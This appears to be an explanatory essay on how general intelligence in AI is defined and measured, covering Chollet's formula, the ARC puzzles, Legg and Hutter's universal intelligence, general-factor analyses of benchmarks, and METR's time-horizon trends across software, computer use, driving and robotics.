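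Chollet defines these three with algorithmic complexity. The complexity $H(s)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $H(s|t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ given $t$ as input. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, $R$ the shortest that scores perfectly on the training examples, and $M$ the system before training.

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains: $P = \frac{H(S) - H(S|M)}{H(S)}$.
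- Generalization difficulty is the share that someone would still have to write if they had both $R$ and $M$: $GD = \frac{H(S|R,M)}{H(S)}$.
- Experience adds up the useful information in each piece of training data $d_t$ that the system, in its state $M_t$ at that moment, has not yet absorbed: $E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \left[H(S|M_t) - H(S|M_t,d_t)\right]$.

$R$ might not solve the task. For example, suppose the training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", which fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right, but it is longer.

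In a hypothetical case, two learners reach the same score, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, both learners start with 200 of those bits ($P = 0.2$), and $GD$ is 0.4. To keep the difficulty equal, the second learner sees the first learner's ten examples a thousand times each. Each example holds 80 bits that the learners lack.

The fast learner absorbs each example at first sight, so its experience is $10 \times 80 / 1000 = 0.8$. The slow learner absorbs only a thousandth of an example at each showing. What it still has to learn from an example falls steadily from 80 bits to nothing and averages 40, so its experience is $10{,}000 \times 40 / 1000 = 400$. If both always succeed and the task has a value of 1, then

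$$I_{\text{fast}} = \frac{0.4}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.4 \qquad I_{\text{slow}} = \frac{0.4}{0.2 + 400} \approx 0.001$$

An ordinary benchmark would rate the two learners equal, but by Chollet's formula the fast one is 400 times as intelligent on this task. The fast learner would still score 0.4 if it were shown all 10,000 examples, because it would learn nothing new from the repeats. A program that starts with the whole solution scores zero because its $GD$ is zero.

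Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues tried to build a version that a computer could evaluate. They had models write programs as simple flow diagrams, and measured generalization difficulty by how far a task's diagram was from the nearest one in the training set. To make the diagrams comparable, they had to use a language in which loops and recursion are difficult to write, so their index covers only a small part of what programmers do.

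A more basic difficulty in applying the formula to language models is deciding what counts as the learner. Chollet treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product, a fixed skill. But a trained language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt (in-context learning), so the network seems to be a learner too. The trillions of words of training text count as experience if the training procedure is the learner, and as priors if the network is, even though the network may need only a few examples of the new task. Either way, the formula's denominator is large, although the model would seem to learn very quickly to someone looking only at the prompt.

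### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles on coloured grids, which have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the size of the resulting grid and the colour of every cell. An attempt fails if any cell is wrong, and Chollet allowed three attempts.

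François Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, and kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. The puzzles use no language and assume only knowledge that psychologists think infants have or soon develop: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

This first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder. A puzzle may combine several rules or apply one differently depending on context. ARC-AGI-2 also excludes puzzles that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules, and includes only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

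ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so blind trial and error does badly. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as the demands the games share with real work.

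The third version comes closest to Chollet's formula because it counts experience, though only in actions. None of the versions measures priors. Chollet assumed that neither the system nor its developers would know anything about the test puzzles. But developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and an ARC score does not distinguish that model from one that needed no practice. Chollet also wanted evidence that success on such a test predicts success at real tasks, and he acknowledged that he did not yet have it for ARC.

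### An average over every environment

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gathered some 70 definitions of intelligence in 2007. They summed them up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula for what they named universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

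Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment that a computer could simulate, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, the same kind of complexity that Chollet writes as $H$. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth. The measure therefore gives simple environments far more weight, though it includes every computable one.

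No program can compute $K$ in general. If one could, a short program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness instead estimated the sum by testing agents on a random sample of small programs.

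A deeper problem is that $K$ depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for very long programs. But here the lengths are exponents, and a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Choosing a language therefore means deciding which environments matter, so the average is less objective than it sounds. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an agent's score can depend entirely on this choice.

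Chollet makes that decision openly by choosing tasks that matter to people. He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about built-in knowledge. An agent that comes with the answers to the simplest environments gets full credit for them under Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence but none under Chollet's formula. Someone who wants a useful machine might reasonably prefer Legg and Hutter's view, since a user cares little whether the machine learned a skill or started with it.

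### Extracting a general factor

Psychologists have a more statistical idea of general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. A general factor is a single quantity that accounts for much of this shared variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives its typical share in people as 40 to 60%. The same method works on any table of scores, such as this invented one for five language models:

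| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 40 |

The analyst first rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores does not dominate. The analyst then correlates the columns. Knowledge has a correlation of 0.8 with both maths and coding, and maths has a correlation of 0.7 with coding. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the three columns that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.59 for knowledge and 0.57 for each of the others. This sum has a variance of 2.53, out of a total of 3 for the three rescaled columns, so the factor accounts for $2.53/3$, or 84%, of the variation. Model E scores highest on it, at 2.0, and B lowest, at −2.0.

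In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this kind of analysis on 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They called it artificial general *achievement* because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Models have improved at everything over time, which would produce a factor by itself, so he also subtracted each benchmark's upward trend. The factor's share fell to 77%, so most of it does not come from newer models being better.

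Krakauer's title refers to a later decline. On four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to specialise in reasoning. The second group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical conclusion. When he adds models one by one to a single sample, the share is still 93% at the end. The newest models also score near the top of the older tests, which leaves little variation for a factor to explain.

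He also finds signs of trade-offs. After he removes the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. The method by itself produces almost exactly this average. When five tests have nearly equal weights, subtracting the factor leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, and five such remainders must have an average correlation of about −0.25. The negative average therefore isn't evidence of trade-offs, though there may be real ones.

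### What a shared factor might be

A strong factor could come from differences in model size rather than a common ability behind the scores. A company that trains a larger model on more text usually gets better results on every benchmark. Subtracting the trend over time does not remove this effect, because two models released on the same day can differ enormously in size. Shared data could also produce a strong factor, since most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and a model trained on more of the web will have seen more history, algebra and code.

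The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a factor can appear even when the underlying abilities are completely independent. Imagine 100 unrelated small skills, and tests that each draw on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 36 skills in common, so their scores will have a correlation of about $36/60 = 0.6$. For $k$ tests with the same correlation $r$ between every pair, the factor's share is

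$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

With five tests this comes to 68%, although there is no general ability anywhere in the model.

For many purposes it doesn't matter which explanation is right. An employer choosing a model for an untried task can rely on the correlation if the task resembles the tests. The explanation matters when the task differs from the tests, because if the factor comes from shared web text, it should weaken on tasks that web text rarely covers.

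The factor also describes only differences between models. A test that every model fails completely has no variation and contributes nothing to the factor, so a group of very limited models could still have a very strong general factor. Krakauer's 90% therefore does not mean that language models are more general than people.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, starts from the assumption that one dimension is enough. It uses the method of the Rosetta Stone study. For each model $m$ and benchmark $b$, the predicted score is

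$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ a measure of how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because a model that took both an old benchmark and a new one shows how their difficulties compare.

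Adding 10 to every $C$ and $D$ would leave the predictions unchanged, as would multiplying both by a constant and dividing $\alpha$ by the same constant. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 162.5, but the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 159 to 165, so the two could be in the opposite order. A model that is excellent at maths and poor at everything else gets a middling score. The index is useful for tracking overall progress, but it cannot show whether ability is one thing or several.

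### Giving a machine a human test battery

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses psychology differently. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult, and it bases its tests on a theory of human abilities. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a leading figure in that theory.

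That theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges abilities in three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out abilities such as smell, touch and bodily movement, and arrive at ten areas worth 10% each:

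| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Most of the tests are tasks an ordinary adult finds easy, such as recalling the plot of a film seen last weekend. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the scores leave out a year of new systems.

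A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 comes from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 scored zero. Without those two areas, GPT-4 would score 34% and GPT-5 59%, a gain of 25 points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can mislead. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and give the example of a system that scores 90% but cannot form lasting memories. Adding up the scores does not fit that comparison well. Multiplying them instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

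They also argue that developers hide weaknesses with what they call "capability contortions." A model that cannot store new memories can reread a very long prompt each time, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. They say these substitutes are expensive and fail on work that builds up over weeks. But people also use notebooks and libraries, and they aren't usually considered less intelligent for it. Whether a substitute should count depends on whether the test is meant to rate the network itself or the whole system a person would use.

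A human test also may not measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question that the theory's long record with people cannot settle. Repeating a list of digits, for example, tests how much a person can hold in mind. A language model can copy the digits from its prompt, so its success may be weak evidence of how well it would handle a complicated argument. Human brains are built alike, and psychologists have checked which test results go together, so they can infer a lot from small tests. Researchers would have to repeat those checks for machines.

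### Whether anything is generally intelligent

Yann LeCun objects to the concept of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because people can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. In December 2025 he supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible patterns. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible tasks. A brain with $10^{14}$ synapses of 32 bits each can be in at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ states, so it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of these tasks.

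The arithmetic is right, but it would apply equally to a computer the size of a planet. Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would ever need. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are extremely general and can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time and memory. LeCun agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

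Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialized. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, with more difficulty in three, and hardly at all in four. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no method of learning beats any other when averaged over every possible problem.

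Chollet still considers generality a meaningful idea, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person tends to run, swim and climb better than an unfit one, so fitness has a general factor, even though no human body could survive on Venus. Human bodies evolved on the savanna but can also play basketball and climb Everest. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree within a stated range of tasks, which is enough to compare machines with people. LeCun's objection refutes any claim that a machine could be good at everything, and it is a fair warning against treating human abilities as the natural limit, but it is compatible with the claim that people can learn more kinds of useful tasks than a chess program can.

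### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to measuring intelligence with numbers. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, as lengths are. Michell charged that psychologists had built tests without first researching whether the attributes being tested had this structure. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people. Somebody with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of somebody with an IQ of 70, because nobody has defined what "twice" would mean.

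Brock compares this to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. He thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes the same mistake when he says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

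OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject profit as a measure, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

Brock is right about most existing scores, but this matters less than he suggests. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks's areas and better in seven, so it ranks higher however the areas are weighted. That ranking doesn't require intelligence to be a quantity, but the claim that GPT-5 is about twice as close to AGI does, so that claim should be dropped. Some related properties are real quantities, such as the number of examples a learner needs. A learner that needs 10,000 examples needs a thousand times as many as one that needs 10, even if we don't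 call the second a thousand times as intelligent.

A stronger reply, from some psychometricians, is that ability would have equal steps after all if real scores closely fitted a model like Epoch's but with the same $\alpha$ for every test. In such a model, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Michell did not accept that a good fit was enough. This defence doesn't apply to Epoch's index anyway, because $\alpha$ differs between benchmarks, so an extra point multiplies the odds by a larger factor on some tests than on others. A ranking is enough to show that newer systems are more general than older ones, but anyone who says that progress has slowed or sped up is assuming that the steps on the scale are equal.

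## Have deep learning systems become more general since 2016?

Deep learning systems have become much more general since 2016. The most famous network of that year could only play Go, whereas a single network today can write software, prove theorems, describe photographs and operate a desktop computer. The generality of the newest systems is harder to judge, because they do some work better than almost any person but often fail at office tasks that take a person an hour or two.

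### A new network for every game

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. It combined tree search with two kinds of network, one that proposed promising moves and one that estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained the first kind on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having the program play against itself.

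AlphaGo's successors needed less human input. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games, and after three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Later that year, AlphaZero used the same method for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind did not give MuZero (2019) the rules of these games, and its method also worked on 57 Atari video games.

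However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not play Go, because its inputs and outputs represented a chessboard. If the training procedure counts as the learner, as it does for Chollet, DeepMind's learner was becoming more general, but each network was as narrow as before.

### Many tasks in one network

GPT-3 (2020), which had 175 billion parameters, could do in-context learning, so users could give it a new task without retraining it. When Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed it some solved addition problems, it got every two-digit problem right, about 80% of three-digit ones and fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. They also told it that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it used the invented word correctly in a sentence.

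Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems they used to test GPT-3 and found only 17, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But someone who understands carrying can add five-digit numbers almost as easily as three-digit ones, and GPT-3 could not. The researchers were unsure whether it learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks from its training.

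DeepMind's 2022 network Gato combined physical action with language and images in one model. DeepMind converted words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into one kind of sequence, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter network to predict what came next. With one set of parameters, Gato could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of its 604 control tasks.

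Much of Gato's training data came from specialist networks that DeepMind had already trained on single tasks, and Gato learned to imitate them. DeepMind had to train it further to add a new task, and its earlier training did not help it learn the Atari game Boxing. Gato comes closest to being many narrow skills stored in one network. GPT-3 could do fewer kinds of tasks, but it could attempt one that nobody had prepared it for.

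In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to write out many intermediate steps before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%. This kind of training is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

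Developers then turned reasoning models into agents, which run programs or click buttons and see the result before choosing the next step. With the right tools, a single model can now debug a program, search the web and fill in a spreadsheet.

### What the scores show

The ARC puzzles are useful evidence of generality because Chollet designed them so that memorised answers would be of little use. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in the first version, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December of that year, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had trained on the public puzzles reached 76%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues reported a best score of 3.0% in May 2025. Fourteen months later, ARC Prize measured 92.5% for a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series.

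Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions. The best model scored 0.50% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around the model during a test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing memory. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels, presumably with the second harness.

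The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen steadily:

| Leading model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index gained about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to the spring of 2024.

Some evidence from inside one company suggests a more recent acceleration. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Those figures include unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays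 METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the case.

### How long a task a model can finish

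METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses units that are easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They paid specialists to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, then ran AI agents on the same tasks.

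For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since a task with $t = h$ gives $p = 0.5$. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which requires tasks $\ln 4/0.6 = 2.3$ doublings shorter than $h$. A model's 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

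A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an employee who knew the code would probably be faster.

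METR's estimates run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about 4 minutes for GPT-4. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives later values from METR's data file, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
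| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. The 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that this difference could be noise. If it is real, the newer model could sometimes do much longer tasks but was not much more dependable on short ones.

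By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, it needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other lengths. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

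The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more secure than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on a separate set of unusual machine-learning problems. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, which is close to METR's.

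Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the end of 2024, so horizon growth probably overstates their progress in those years and understates their progress since.

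### Outside software

Software is a favourable case for AI, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to driving and to nine benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests and computer use. For many of these, only an overall score for each model had been published, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score. This estimate can be far off when a model's horizon is much longer or shorter than the tasks.

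METR found that time horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Horizons for driving grew much more slowly. METR found no field in which progress had stopped.

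A video's length was a poor measure of how hard it was to answer questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which would imply a time horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. METR declined to treat that as a real ability, because a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it.

The comparison is biased towards success. Benchmarks are usually cheap to run and easy to score, which also makes them easy to train for. METR points out that management and nursing are two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, and that the nine benchmarks hardly test the skills either job needs.

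#### Using a computer

Computer use has since improved as METR's trend implied, at least for short tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark consists of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. People complete about 73% of them, and the best systems completed a little over 40% when Epoch AI discussed the benchmark in an essay on time horizons. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a corrected version.

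Longer tasks proved much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to read a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and recover an employee number from an earlier report. It also has to notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the job, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

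When the benchmark was introduced, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full. Its average partial score was 54.8%, so it earned about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it did not finish. If every task took 1.6 hours, METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 would convert that 20.6% completion rate into a 50% horizon of about 20 minutes. Opus 4.6, an older model from the same family, had a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks.

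Yuan and colleagues found that the agents forgot constraints, overlooked information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, and skipped the final check. The agents seldom failed because they could not click or type. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their mistakes. Some tasks that people found easy were hard for the agents, so the time a person needs for a task is a poorer guide to its difficulty for agents here than in programming.

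Later models do better, though by how much is unclear. Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort twice on its *Computer Use* leaderboard, with full-completion rates of 44.3% and 31.4%, and doesn't explain why. Steel, which also tracks the scores, notes that the benchmark has had two releases with different tasks and grading, which may account for the two results. Steel also records 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that Anthropic had modified. Even the lowest of these scores is 50% higher than the June result. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial score rather than a full-completion rate.

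#### Driving and household robots

METR measured progress in driving by the time between failures of Tesla's self-driving software, which doubled about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in five years, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 33,000-fold.

Tesla aims to have its cars drive almost anywhere, with a person ready to take over. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in parts of certain cities that the company has mapped in detail. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers counted 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. This is good evidence that deep learning can outperform people in a restricted setting, but rather weak evidence that it is general.

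Household robots are further behind. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The model had trained on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 other homes, along with data from the web and other robots. In an unfamiliar kitchen or bedroom, a robot running the model could put dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket, though not reliably. Performance improved as the company added training homes, which suggests that the skill carried over to new rooms.

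Later that year another company, 1X, began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot, and offered to have an employee remotely guide it through chores it had not learned. Robots have had another year to improve, so these examples are a lower limit on what they can do now.

### Uneven within a single job

The unevenness appears even in fields where AI is strongest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents, working without help on real research tasks, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. A human researcher who monitored training runs that well would probably be better at the other two tasks.

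Overall success rates rose quickly between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These 80% figures are only suggestive, because they are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those OpenAI reported, but they resemble the pattern in METR's table, where occasional success on long tasks grew faster than reliability on short ones.

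Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, uses data of this kind to challenge METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can do in real research, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the chart implied. He seems right about task length, because 2.2 hours is far below METR's figures for models released months earlier. Whether he is right about growth depends on the success rate one chooses. Researchers who see agents improve will also give them harder work, which holds the success rate down.

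METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. The models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that the models fell short.

Performance also varies widely on professional work that developers *can* score automatically. On the leaderboards that Snorkel AI collects, GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1% of a set of scientific workflows but only 15.8% of tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets, though that is the best result on that test. Part of the gap reflects how hard the designers made each test, so the scores do not show that Astra is four times better at science than at finance.

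### Whether general intelligence has arrived

In 2023, computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that artificial general intelligence was already here. They compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slower and less reliable than later machines, but it was the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for almost any calculation. They wrote that language models are general in a similar way, since they handle many topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and can follow new instructions.

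This argument separates the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them. A person can be a mediocre cook, a nervous driver and a poor speller and still be generally intelligent, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. But GPT-3 might qualify under this definition, so achieving general intelligence in this sense would not prove that machines can do most human work.

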